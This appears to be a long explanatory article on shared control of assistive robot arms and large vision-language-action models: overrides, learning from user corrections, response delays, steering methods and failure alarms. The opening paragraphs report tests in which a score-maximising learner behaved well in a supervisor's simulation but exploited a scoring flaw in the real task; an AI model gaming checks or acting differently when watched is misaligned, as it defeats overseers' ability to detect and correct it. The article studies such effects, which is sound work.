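The agents that left the switch alone also drank the whisky, because their learning methods ignored anything that changed their actions. A robot arm trained this way might leave the override alone but also fail to allow for a worn joint that often moves the wrong way.

In a third test, the supervisor first simulated the program's policy and stopped the real task if the program exploited a flaw in the scoring. The method that searched for the highest score learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor stopped the real task every time. Q-learning scored worse, but its designers could see that the scoring was wrong.

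The guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the program keeps a separate value for each combination of a limited number of states and actions, tries every combination again and again, and adjusts its estimates by suitably shrinking steps. A neural network that learns from a few weeks of use at home meets none of these conditions. The program must also record the action the machine took, not the one the program proposed. If the program proposes "right", the user steers left and the log records "right", the program will attribute the result of the user's action to its own, and the override will affect even Q-learning's estimates. *Physical AI* recommends logging both actions, along with who was in control.

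Finally, the override must not affect the reward. RLIF deliberately breaks this condition by penalising takeovers. Q-OIL, developed by Teegavarapu and colleagues, instead gives a bonus for actions taken during an intervention. With a single set of value estimates, the bonus would spread back to the behaviour that provoked the takeover and reward it. Q-OIL therefore keeps a second set of estimates that never includes the bonus, and uses it to value everything that happens later.

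If the controller ignored overrides, a wheelchair user would have to stop the same quick route every day. It would be better for the controller to learn why the user objects. If it learned to keep the hand away from the user's laptop, it would assign a lower value to every route over the laptop, including those the user can't see. *Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions needn't mean improvement. The user may have stopped noticing the mistakes, so the designer would need to check failures as well as overrides.

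### When the user and the controller both adapt

Users learn from overrides too. Suppose the arm always stops 4 centimetres to the right of the cup. The user learns to steer 4 centimetres left, and that night an update shifts the arm 4 centimetres left as well. The next morning, the user still steers left out of habit, and the arm stops 4 centimetres to the left of the cup.

In a simple model, the update removes a share a of the error e, and the user removes a share b:

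next error = (1 − a − b)·e

If the user and the update each remove the whole error, it changes sides every day and never shrinks. If the user removes all of it and the update only a fifth, the error falls from 4 centimetres to 0.8 on the other side, and then to 0.16. Real users don't adjust this neatly, but similar struggles occur. Kelly and colleagues describe how pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting, and how people who notice they have less authority tend to push harder.

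Losey and Bajcsy's team found some signs that a learning robot is harder to get used to. Ten people corrected an arm that learned from their pushes and another that yielded to each push, then returned to its original plan. People needed much less effort with the learning arm and thought it understood them better, but they did not find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". People improved marginally on their second attempt with the arm that didn't learn, but not with the one that did. This difference is weak evidence, since attempt number had no significant effect on performance with either arm.

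Updating a muscle-controlled device could waste some of what its user has learned. The walkers in Cain and colleagues' experiment needed two sessions to benefit from muscle control of the ankle device. If an update had changed the gain between those sessions, the same calf activity would have produced a different push, and the walkers might have had to adapt again. Retraining a brain interface's decoder could likewise make the same brain activity produce a different movement. This is only an inference from how the devices work, because Cain and colleagues didn't change the controller after people had learned it.

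Several people may also share one robot arm, for example in a care home. In simulations described in *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), one user's corrections changed where and why other users later intervened, but not how often. Deleting that user's corrections from the training data would therefore not remove all their influence, because the other users responded to a robot that those corrections had shaped.

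### Making updates easier to live with

Small updates give users time to adjust. However, *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that when a robot learns in batches, people may not know which correction caused a change. If it responds at once, they can see how it interpreted each correction. They may also expect it never to repeat a mistake they have corrected. A designer could therefore have the robot adjust slightly right after each correction and tell the user that it may need a few more corrections.

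Freezing part of the controller limits what an update can change. ILSA retrains only one part of its network and keeps using the original training data, which helps it retain old skills. But the arm could keep a skill and still perform it differently, so the user may still predict its movements wrongly. Bahety and colleagues' method leaves the robot model unchanged and adds separate rules, so a designer could list the rules and let the user turn any of them off. For a retrained network, the designer could save the previous version and provide a button to restore it. The saved version would be most useful right after a bad update, before the user has adapted to the new one.

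The arm should also announce its changes. If it learns by adjusting feature weights, the message can be exact, such as "I now carry cups closer to the table". Changes to a retrained network are harder to summarise, but the maker could run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and show the user where they differ. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Losey and Bajcsy's team tested whether announcements, smaller steps or a way to restore earlier behaviour would help people keep up with a learning arm.

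An update can also change the override. ILSA compares the user's push with the network's proposed motion, so retraining the network changes which pushes take over, even though the 60-degree limit stays the same. A rule that depends only on the stick, like the one in Zhou and colleagues' takeover mode, works the same after every update.

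## Why is a large robot model hard to override?

Zhou and colleagues' takeover mode lets users immediately override a vision-language-action model, or VLA, but they lose the model's skill while they push the joystick. Many researchers want users to keep that skill while steering the model, so they let the joystick influence how the model generates its motion. Whether the user can still override the arm then depends on how the model works.

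### From noise to motion

The VLA in *π0* (2024) receives two or three camera images, a text instruction and the arm's joint angles. A large network built from a language model processes them, and a second set of weights, the action expert, produces an action chunk, a block of future motor commands.

The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in steps. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write each step as

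A ← A + (1/n)·v(A, o, τ)

Here A is the whole chunk, o is what the robot observes, n is the number of steps, and τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). The network's output v is the direction in which to change the chunk. Engineers train the network by mixing a demonstrated chunk with noise and teaching it to output the demonstration minus the noise. Suppose a chunk were a single number, every demonstration had the value 1, and the noise came out as −0.6. The correct direction would be 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6, and four steps of 0.4 would lead from −0.6 to 1. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that also uses four steps and runs its large network only once per chunk.

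When demonstrations differ, the starting noise helps determine how the arm moves. If half the demonstrations went left around the sugar bowl and half went right, one draw of noise may send the arm left and the next right, even though the camera images are identical.

The π0.5 model that Black and colleagues used produces chunks of 50 commands, and the robot executes 50 commands a second, so each chunk covers one second. Robots usually execute only the first part of a chunk before moving on to a new one. Simple systems pause the arm while the model computes the next chunk, while faster ones compute it as the arm carries out the current chunk.

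### A push that arrives after the plan

New images keep arriving while a chunk runs, but the model doesn't use them until it generates the next chunk. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) calls this an open-loop blind spot. If a push on the joystick reaches the arm only through the model, it is also ignored until the next chunk is generated.

Suppose the robot executes 25 commands from each chunk, and the next chunk takes 0.12 seconds to compute, about as long as π0.5 needed in Black and colleagues' tests. The system reads the cameras and the stick once every half second, just early enough to have the next chunk ready. A push on the stick just before a reading changes the motion 0.12 seconds later, but a push just after it has to wait for the next reading too, so the delay is 0.62 seconds. A hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels about 12 centimetres during that delay, on top of the distance it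 covers while the user notices the mistake and reacts.

Larger models can take longer to respond. Black and colleagues cite a latency of 321 milliseconds for a model with seven billion parameters, even after its developers had optimised it for speed. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) adds that the effect of delay grows as models get larger and robots need faster control.

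Executing fewer commands from each chunk makes the robot more responsive but can make it indecisive. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) gives examples of both effects. A robot that executed 50 commands at a time carried on with its plan after failing to grasp a cube. With five at a time, it grasped the cube but stalled before moving it, and on another task it oscillated instead of pressing a button.

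Black and colleagues' remedy is real-time chunking. While the model computes a new chunk, the system freezes the commands that the arm will execute in the meantime, and the model fills in the rest to fit them. The new chunk also follows the remainder of the old plan, but more loosely for actions further in the future. In tests on a two-armed robot, extra delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds did not slow its work, whereas a robot that paused between chunks got steadily slower as the delay grew. But a user who pushes hard to the left wants the robot to depart from the old plan, so a designer who adds this method to shared control has to let the new chunk differ more from the old plan when the user intervenes.

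On the real arm, Zhou and colleagues' system compared the user's current command with the model's 15 times a second, so a push could override the model directly, without waiting for a new chunk.

### Two good plans with a bad average

Black and colleagues illustrate another difficulty. Suppose a robot arm's current chunk of actions takes it above an obstacle, but the next chunk, based on a slightly later view, takes it below. Switching between them jerks the arm, and averaging them can take it towards the obstacle. In their simulations, averaging overlapping chunks worked badly even without delay. On the real robot, with the extra delays, averaging made the arm oscillate so strongly that it triggered the protective stop.

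Averaging the user's command with the model's can fail in the same way. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks, users had to push steadily against the model, and equal averaging left them little motion of their own. Across the simulated tasks, people succeeded in 44% of attempts with averaging, the same as under manual control, and in 65.5% with takeover.

A third rule did best in simulation, at 75%. It sets the model's share of control from the angle θ between the two commands:

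model's share = 1 / (1 + exp(−6·cos θ))

When the commands are directly opposed, the model's share is 0.2%, so the user can override it almost completely. At right angles, its share is 50%. But the two cups start only 19 degrees apart, so if the user points the stick at the left-hand cup while the model heads for the right-hand one, the model's share is 99.7%. As with ILSA's 60-degree limit, the user has to push sideways instead, and pushing straight left lowers the model's share to 27%. On the real arm, the angle rule reached 67.2%, compared with 77.4% for takeover. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when the commands partly disagree, for example about which way to go round an obstacle, the angle rule and equal averaging can both cause a collision.

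### Two numbers from the user, eighty from the model

A two-axis joystick supplies two numbers at a time. The model in Chan and Kao (2026), *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, produces 80 numbers for each chunk, eight for each of ten steps. The designer has to decide how to fill in the numbers the joystick doesn't supply.

In a takeover, everything the user isn't controlling stays still. The designer can instead repeat the user's current push for the whole chunk, which assumes that the user will keep pushing the same way. The designer can also let the model fill in what the user leaves out. This preserves the model's skill, but a push to the left may then also lower the hand or turn the wrist.

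*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of π0.5 that generates 32 numbers per step, but the robot executes only eight. The other 24 still affect how the model refines those eight, and no joystick command corresponds to them.

### When the user lets go

An arm may return to the wrong cup after a takeover because the model keeps no record of the correction. Chan and Kao's model has no memory of earlier images or actions, so it generates each chunk as if the user had never intervened.

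Moving the arm is sometimes enough. In one of Song and colleagues' runs, a user had the robot open a drawer and then told it to put a grape inside. The arm stayed at the drawer until the user pulled it back, after which it went to the grape by itself. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) relies on the same effect. A person gives one sentence, the system turns it into a short nudge, and the model continues alone. The two illustrated nudges lasted 0.5 and 0.2 seconds. The benefit is

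gain = p·ρ − (1 − p)·β

where p is how often the model fails without help, ρ is the share of those failures that the nudge rescues, and β is the share of successes that it spoils. If the model fails 20% of the time and the same nudge rescues half of the failures but spoils 10% of the successes, success rises by only 2 percentage points.

When the VLA's instruction is the problem, the system has to change it. *I See What You Want* (2026) describes a model that infers a person's task from camera images while they drive the robot, then gives the VLA a description of that task as its new instruction when the person hands over control. This could stop the arm from resuming an old plan, but a wrong description would start it on another wrong plan. Showing the user the description before the arm moves would give them a chance to catch the error.

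The gripper needs its own rule. In Zhou and colleagues' system, when a user opens or closes the gripper on the real arm, the model can't change it for five seconds. This stops the model from immediately dropping what the user has just grasped, but if the user takes longer than that to carry a cup, the model could open the gripper on the way.

### Adding noise to the user's command

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) improved a user's commands without first inferring a goal. They trained a diffusion model on expert demonstrations with the goals removed. During use, the program adds noise to the user's command, which blurs small errors, and the model then removes the noise, which turns the command into something an expert might do. A setting, γ, determines how much noise to add. At 0 the user's command is unchanged, and at 1 the noise erases it completely.

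A one-dimensional example shows what the user gives up. Suppose experts move either fully left (−1) or fully right (1), equally often, and the program starts from (1 − γ)·u + γ·noise, where u is the user's push and the noise follows a standard bell curve. If the cleaning always leads to the expert motion on the same side of zero, the chance that a push to the left moves the arm right is:

| γ | Full push left (−1) | Light push left (−0.3) |
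|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | under 0.01% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

If the program draws new noise ten times a second, a 7% chance of a wrong movement means one about every second and a half. With the stick at rest, the arm would move left or right at random, so letting go wouldn't stop it. Yoneda and colleagues saw similar effects in simulation. At high settings, a simulated user who always wanted the left-hand goal ended up at each goal about equally often. In a landing game, an assisted simulated pilot that gave no commands landed on target 27% of the time.

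At a moderate setting, the method helped users. In the landing game, 17 people succeeded in 32% of attempts with it and 2% without it. When 14 people used a real arm to place a disc on one of two posts, the method raised their success rate from 89% to 100% and cut the average number of steps by about a third. A VLA won't necessarily show the same gains. When Song and colleagues adapted the method to their version of π0.5, they had to fill the 24 unused numbers with pure noise, and the arm moved erratically, with a typical acceleration four times as high as with their own method.

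*FlashBack* (2025) points out that standard diffusion also adds fresh noise at every cleaning step, which can push the result towards an unwanted motion. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, avoid random noise. A person gives a rough direction, and the program runs the model backwards to find the noise that would have produced that direction, then runs the model forwards from that noise. Infinitely small steps would return the rough direction unchanged, but with ten steps, small errors accumulate and draw the result towards motions the model has learned. For example, an empty gripper above a table tends to move down towards an object.

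The team tested this method on 42 simulated tasks that the model almost never completed alone. The method raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on 11 tasks, while adding random noise did so on only four. Another AI model gave the directions, so the comparison shows that the method preserves a direction better than adding noise does, but not that people find it easier to use.

### Stepping in only when every goal would benefit

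A controller can also leave the user's command alone unless it is clearly bad. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the program compares the user's action with one from a diffusion model like Yoneda and colleagues', and replaces the user's action only if the model's is better for every goal the user might have. In the two-cup example, the program replaces a push down into the table because it is bad for reaching either cup. It allows a push to the left because that is good for reaching the left-hand cup, no matter how likely it seems that the user wants the right-hand one.

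Eight people played the landing game alone, with the diffusion model always active, and with this selective version:

| Result | Alone | Always active | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on target | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |

Constant help prevented more crashes, but it often kept people from landing or took them to the wrong place. People also felt more in control when the help was selective.

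The rule protects the user's choice of goal only if that goal is among those the program evaluates. The arm might block someone who wants to press a cloth against the table, because pressing down is bad for picking up either cup. The program also needs a reliable estimate of how good each action is for each goal. McMahan and colleagues got theirs from an expert program that was given the target and trained in the game for up to three million steps. They suggest learning the estimate from recorded demonstrations instead. A VLA that only imitates demonstrations has no such estimate, so a designer would have to train one for the kitchen.

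### Guiding the model as it generates

*VG-Steer* (2026) describes a technique that many recent systems share. The designer leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small push to each refinement step to move the finished chunk towards an objective. In shared control, the objective is to match the joystick input.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal compromise. Take a single number again, and suppose the model's motions centre on m with a spread (standard deviation) of s. The user's push u reflects what they want with a spread of 0.3. The best estimate of the intended motion is

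w·u + (1 − w)·m, with w = s² / (s² + 0.3²)

where w is the user's weight. If the model commands 1 (full speed right) and the user −1:

| Model's spread | User's weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80, fast towards the wrong cup |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | −0.47, back at about half speed |

This is linear blending in which the model's share of control depends on its certainty. The same push from a user has far less influence when the model is highly certain, even if the model is wrong.

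The result changes if the model has two possible plans. Suppose it assigns a probability of 90% to going right and 10% to going left, each with a spread of 0.1. A light push of −0.2 fits the left-hand plan much better. Bayes' rule then raises that plan's probability to 86%, and if the arm follows it, the hand moves left at 0.92 of full speed. With guidance, users can easily choose among motions that are already plausible under the model, but they can hardly make it produce any others. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) criticizes most steering methods for this limitation.

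Assistron uses guidance of this kind but doesn't measure the model's spread. Measuring it for every chunk would take too long, so Song and colleagues replace s² with a fixed schedule:

r² = (1 − τ)² / ((1 − τ)² + τ²)

This falls from 1 to 0 as the chunk takes shape. At each step, the system adds

((1 − τ)/τ) · (u − â) / (r² + σ²)

to the model's direction, where â is the current estimate of the finished chunk and σ is the assumed spread of the user's command. A designer can give the user more influence by lowering σ. The formula contains no measure of how sure the model is, so the weights in the table don't apply to Assistron. The model's certainty still matters, because its own refinement keeps pulling the chunk towards the motions it prefers. The designer therefore can't calculate in advance whether a full push will turn the hand back, as they can with a fixed average.

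### What people gained from Assistron

In Assistron, the user tells the robot what to do by voice, and π0.5 moves the arm. Song and colleagues noticed that the model often interpreted a task correctly but failed at the moment of contact, for example by closing the gripper beside an object. A small network monitors the wrist camera's images for such moments. When it detects one and the model's planned actions include opening or closing the gripper, the system suspends the gripper action and alerts the user on the screen and through the joystick. The user then guides the arm and operates the gripper. The user can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

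The detector classified 81.2% of test images correctly, so it will sometimes trigger a request for help too late or for no reason. To make the arm respond faster, the team used a quicker implementation of the model and adapted Black and colleagues' real-time chunking. The system keeps the commands the arm will execute while the model computes, then follows the user's current command instead of the old plan. This raised the update rate from 8 to 15 times a second. At 20 centimetres a second, the hand now moves 1.3 centimetres between updates instead of 2.5.

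Seventeen non-disabled novices tried the system. They had seven minutes to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and place a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. Each of the five tasks counted for 20% of the score:

| Method | Partial success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| VLA with voice commands only | 13.7% | Always ran out of time |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 seconds |
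| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 seconds |

Assistron made a weak model useful, but people did slightly better with the joystick alone and finished 19 seconds sooner on average. With Assistron, they steered for 41.7% of the time and spoke for 14.8%, and the arm worked alone for the rest. They reported significantly less mental and physical effort than with the joystick, and they rated Assistron as quicker even though it was slower. However, they trusted it less than direct control.

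People who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a longer joystick time also increases the calculated saving. The correlation would be encouraging if it held for people with motor impairments, but none took part.

In a separate test on the grape task, guidance produced significantly shorter paths than averaging or direct control, but the team reports a significant time saving only over direct control.

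Song and colleagues say that local corrections can't reliably fix the error if the model misinterprets the instruction or moves the arm toward an irrelevant part of the scene. They also say their method assumes that the user's corrections resemble motions the model might produce. A user who wants to push the sugar bowl aside with the back of the robot's hand may be asking for a motion that appears in few demonstrations, in which case the arm will resist the correction however hard the user pushes.

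### Other ways to steer a large model

Chan and Kao steer a different kind of VLA, which generates each chunk as a series of codes, starting with the broad shape of the motion and adding detail later. When the user presses one of six direction keys, the system replaces the first few codes, and the model generates the rest to fit. The arm went to the block the user had chosen in 38% of trials with one replaced code and in every trial with two. With six, it took less efficient paths and sometimes overshot, because the model had fewer codes left with which to refine the motion.

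This method could correct a misunderstanding. The model always picked up the wrong block when given two particular instructions, and steering raised its success on both from 0% to 100%. The model could already pick up all the blocks, so the user only had to choose among plans it had. Seven people also used the keys on household tasks. Success at putting a banana in a drawer and closing it rose from 10% to 72.5%, and progress at swapping two sponges rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. Chan and Kao did not test people under manual control, which did better than shared control in Song and colleagues' study, so it's unclear how much the model contributed. This kind of model is also slower to respond because it writes the codes one by one.

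Guiding a model's generation process has not clearly worked better than applying simple rules outside the model. In a simulated kitchen, Zhou and colleagues' angle rule averaged 93% success, compared with 66% and 80% for two methods that guide generation and 45% for the same model alone. But an expert operated the controls when the angle rule was tested and could respond to each mistake, while the other methods followed a target position or a prediction of future states.

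In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a small learned correction to the user's command, without a model that could do the task alone. They trained the correction in simulation with a simulated operator built from less than five minutes of recorded human control. In tests with 16 people, it helped novices succeed more often at fitting pegs and gears, and helped experienced operators thread nuts faster. If the designer limits the correction to 2 centimetres a second and the user can command 20, the user can always outweigh it. But these users controlled every direction of the hand's motion with a device designed for it. Someone with a two-axis joystick would still have to switch modes, because the correction is too small to do the reaching for them.

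### A separate path to manual control

Song and colleagues propose that a future system could detect corrections outside the model's usual range and fall back to plain manual control. An automatic detector would help users who don't realise that the model is counteracting their corrections. But it could miss a case where the user needs it, so users should also be able to switch to manual control themselves.

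That switch is a real override only if the joystick's commands reach the motors without passing through the model. It should cancel the rest of the current chunk and keep the arm under manual control until the user hands control back, so that letting go of the stick stops the arm. Large models often run on a separate computer, so the switch should also work if the model crashes or the network fails. When the user hands control back, the model should start from a new chunk and, if it had misunderstood the task, a new instruction.

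How useful manual control is depends on how well people can drive the arm. Song and colleagues' novices achieved 96.3% partial success with the joystick, but Zhou and colleagues' participants completed only 34.5% of tasks manually. Zhou's participants watched through a webcam, had 50 seconds per task and failed if they knocked anything over. Someone who can barely steer the arm might only be able to stop it and back it away from their face, but that is still enough to prevent an injury.

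A skilled user may find manual control less work than shared control. In Zhou and colleagues' case study, a man with quadriplegia rated the workload of controlling the real robot arm himself at 27.5 out of 100, and rated the three shared methods between 36.7 and 44.2. He had years of experience with robot arms but no training with the shared methods, so practice might narrow the gap.

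## Can anyone foresee what a large robot model will do?

A switch to manual control helps only if the user can tell when to press it. With a simple controller, users can learn this by reading its rule or trying it in a few dozen positions. Both work much less well with a vision-language-action model (VLA).

### Why rules and experience help less

A VLA builds its motion from random noise, which can determine which way the arm goes around the sugar bowl. That alone prevents a rule based only on what the user can see and say from predicting the motion exactly. Such a rule could at best give the odds.

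An approximate rule is also hard to find. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of four VLAs, which are the numbers a network computes between its inputs and its output. They fitted weighted sums of these numbers to the hand's position and to the command for its next movement, recorded at the same moment. The sums recovered the position well, with R² between 0.81 and 1 (1 is perfect). Even with full access to the activations, they were much worse at recovering the command, especially on data from real robots. This doesn't prove that no readable rule could work in one kitchen.

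Small changes in the setup can also make a user's experience useless for predicting what the robot will do. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that VLAs' success rates on simulated tabletop tasks fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. A wheelchair user who has watched the arm fetch cups for a month has learned how it behaves with the camera at one angle. If someone knocks the camera, the arm may move differently even though it looks the same to the user.

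Wording can matter just as much. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, searched for pairs of instructions that mean the same thing but produce very different results in simulation:

| Model | Wording that worked | Wording that failed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" (100%) | "switch on the hot plate" (2%) |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" (100%) | "turn on the stove" (6%) |
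| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" (69%) | the same without "purple" (8%) |

The π0 model had even been trained on reworded instructions to make it less sensitive to wording. Users can't protect themselves by always phrasing instructions a certain way, because adding "purple" raised success by 61 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. These are extreme cases, though. Among the pairs that Watts and Cui tested on π0.5, 44% made a significant difference on tasks from its final training, but only 5% did on other tasks, which is about what chance would produce.

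*LIBERO-Plus* found, by contrast, that models are largely insensitive to wording because they tend to ignore the instruction. Both findings can be true, since rewording an instruction won't affect a model that ignores it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that a single score for language robustness would depend heavily on how the testers altered the instructions. One model it tested ranked second for general robustness but fifth for handling rewordings.

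A model's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on another. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026), one model put a book in a desk caddy in 80% of attempts but put two moka pots on a stove in only 12%. In *Body and Soul* (2026), Shen, Chen and colleagues tested the model Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in simulated kitchens. It succeeded in 81.9% of attempts at single skills, 54.7% at combinations it had trained on and 32.8% at new combinations.

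People don't seem to be good at predicting whether a robot will succeed at one task from how often it succeeds at a similar one. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 101 people information about a robot, asked how confident they were that it would succeed at a task, and then played a video of the attempt. Only a success rate for that same task significantly improved their predictions. A success rate for a similar task and descriptions of likely failures did not, although most people called all of this information useful.

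Even when given the right success rate, people predicted only 61.9% of outcomes correctly. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so always predicting success would have done slightly better. The 61.9% figure may understate people's judgement, because the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. But the success rates came from real tests of the same tasks, and a robot at home would have to estimate its chances at a task nobody had tested.

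### Does the motion follow the instruction?

A user who has just told a robot what to do might at least expect to foresee its goal. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) investigated this in five VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then gave it a different scene and instruction. At every step, they replaced some of its new activations with the recorded ones. If the recorded activations represented a goal such as "pick up the bowl", the arm should reach for the bowl in the new scene. If they represented a path, it should repeat the old motion.

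π0.5 reproduced the first task's motion in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The other models varied:

| Model | Motion closer to the inserted task | Success at the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |

The middle column leaves out steps where the motion was about equally close to both tasks. These made up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 and 60% for X-VLA.

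The figures near 50% average very different results. SmolVLA repeated the old motion 78.6% of the time when the researchers inserted activations into the part that generates motion, and 25.6% when they inserted them into the part that processes images and language. GR00T's rate ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% across sets of tasks. Neither model ever completed the instructed task, so the insertion disrupted them even when it didn't make them repeat the old motion.

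Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm. With inserted activations, the arm did the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without the inserted activations, it never did. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded place and inserted the activations, the arm went to the recorded place in all 50 attempts.

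The 99.6% result is weaker evidence about everyday behaviour than it seems. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate motion, just before the output, so the overwrite was likely to change the motion. The experiment shows that these layers hold a path to a place, not a description of an object that the arm could then find elsewhere. In normal use, the model recomputes the path from new camera images. When the researchers moved the object on the real table and inserted nothing, the arm went to the object's new position.

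Tests that changed only the words give better evidence of how much the instruction matters. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene largely reveals the goal, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks that share one scene. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time without an instruction on the first set, but only 12% on the second. The words therefore matter most when the scene leaves the goal open, as it does with two cups. In a scene that suggests one familiar task, the arm may do that task whatever the user says. When told *not* to do the task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts, so a user can't rely on saying "don't pick up the cup" in place of a stop button.

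Grant and colleagues could tell from a model's activations what type of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes policies that keep pursuing the original target after the instruction changes, even though the new target can be read from their activations. So an engineer who finds the right target in a network's activations can't conclude that the arm will go there.

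### Alarms that read the network

If people can't foresee a failure, a program that reads the activations might. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built such a program, called VLA-TuG:

1. Record many attempts at many tasks. An AI model watches the videos and marks when each failure first became apparent.
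2. At every step, average the activations for each camera and for the instruction, and pass them to a small network that remembers earlier steps.
3. Train this network to output a score near 1 at every step before a failure and near 0 throughout successful attempts. Leave out the steps after a failure, so that the network learns what leads to a failure and not what one looks like afterwards.
4. Choose a threshold h, and raise an alarm the first time the score reaches it.

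A lower threshold gives more warnings and more false alarms. The designer sets two targets, such as false alarms in at most 20% of successful attempts and timely alarms in at least 35% of failures. The program then tests many thresholds on attempts that it didn't use for training. It accepts a threshold only if it meets both targets and luck is unlikely to explain the result. If no threshold passes, the program reports that it can't meet the targets. The guarantee, which holds with 90% confidence, covers new attempts at the same kinds of task but not unfamiliar tasks.

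Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the procedure 14 times with different tasks held back, using a GR00T model in simulation. The table shows averages for the runs in which a threshold passed:

| False-alarm target | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 16% | 58% | 37% |
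| 30% | 15% | 25% | 68% | 51% |
| 50% | 31% | 59% | 85% | 78% |

With a false-alarm target of 10%, no threshold passed in any run. With a 20% target, the system missed nearly two thirds of failures on unseen tasks or caught them too late.

False alarms would be a bigger problem at home than these figures suggest. In the simulations, more than half of the attempts failed, so most alarms were correct. Suppose an arm fails in only one reach out of 20, and the alarm performs as it did in the first row for unseen tasks. In 1,000 reaches, about 18 of the 50 failures would trigger a timely alarm, while 147 successful reaches would trigger a false one. A user who stops the arm at every alarm would interrupt about eight successful reaches for each failure caught in time, and would probably start to ignore the alarm.

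The results on a real arm were weaker. Podolinsky and colleagues scored each alarm by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Flagging attempts at random would score 20%. VLA-TuG scored 47.6% on familiar real-world tasks but only 25.8% on unseen ones, about the same as an earlier method's 25.1%.

"In time" here means no later than the moment the mistake becomes apparent, which could leave the user no head start at all. Rogers and colleagues used a stricter test. They saved the simulator's state during each failed attempt and let the model continue from there several times. The point of no return is the moment after which the model almost never recovers, with an estimated success rate of 10% or less. A useful alarm has to come before it:

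| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures with a useful alarm | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Podolinsky and colleagues' simulations ran at 20 steps a second, so 70 steps is 3.5 seconds. That is long enough for most people to grab a joystick, but the predictor gave a useful warning for only a third of failures at that threshold. The test used new attempts at the same ten tasks, whose success rates differed widely, so the predictor may have relied partly on which tasks were hard rather than on signs that an attempt was failing. The point of no return is also when the model can no longer recover, which may differ for a person. Someone who takes over might still save a reach after that point, or might lack the skill to save one before it.

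An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what is about to go wrong. In Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulated dataset, 37% of failures involved the wrong object, which is the two-cup problem. VLA-TuG is designed to identify the type of failure, but on unseen tasks its first guess was right only 20% to 26% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, so a user alerted to a failure would usually not know what to look for.

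### Adjusting features inside the network

Buurmeijer and colleagues use weighted sums of activations to change a model's behaviour as well as to read it. A feature here is anything measurable about the motion, such as how high the hand lifts an object. The readout is

estimate = W·x + b

where x is the list of activations in one layer, and W and b come from fitting recorded examples. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the program adds the smallest change to x that brings it back:

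change = (limit − estimate)·W / ‖W‖²

Suppose a layer had only two activations, x = (2, 1), with W = (3, 4) and b = 5. The estimated lift is 6 + 4 + 5 = 15 centimetres. To lower the estimate to a limit of 10, the formula adds −5·(3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8) to the activations. They become (1.4, 0.2), and the estimate becomes 4.2 + 0.8 + 5 = 10. The remaining layers then compute the motion from the changed activations. The formula guarantees only that the estimate meets the limit, so the researchers had to measure what the robot did.

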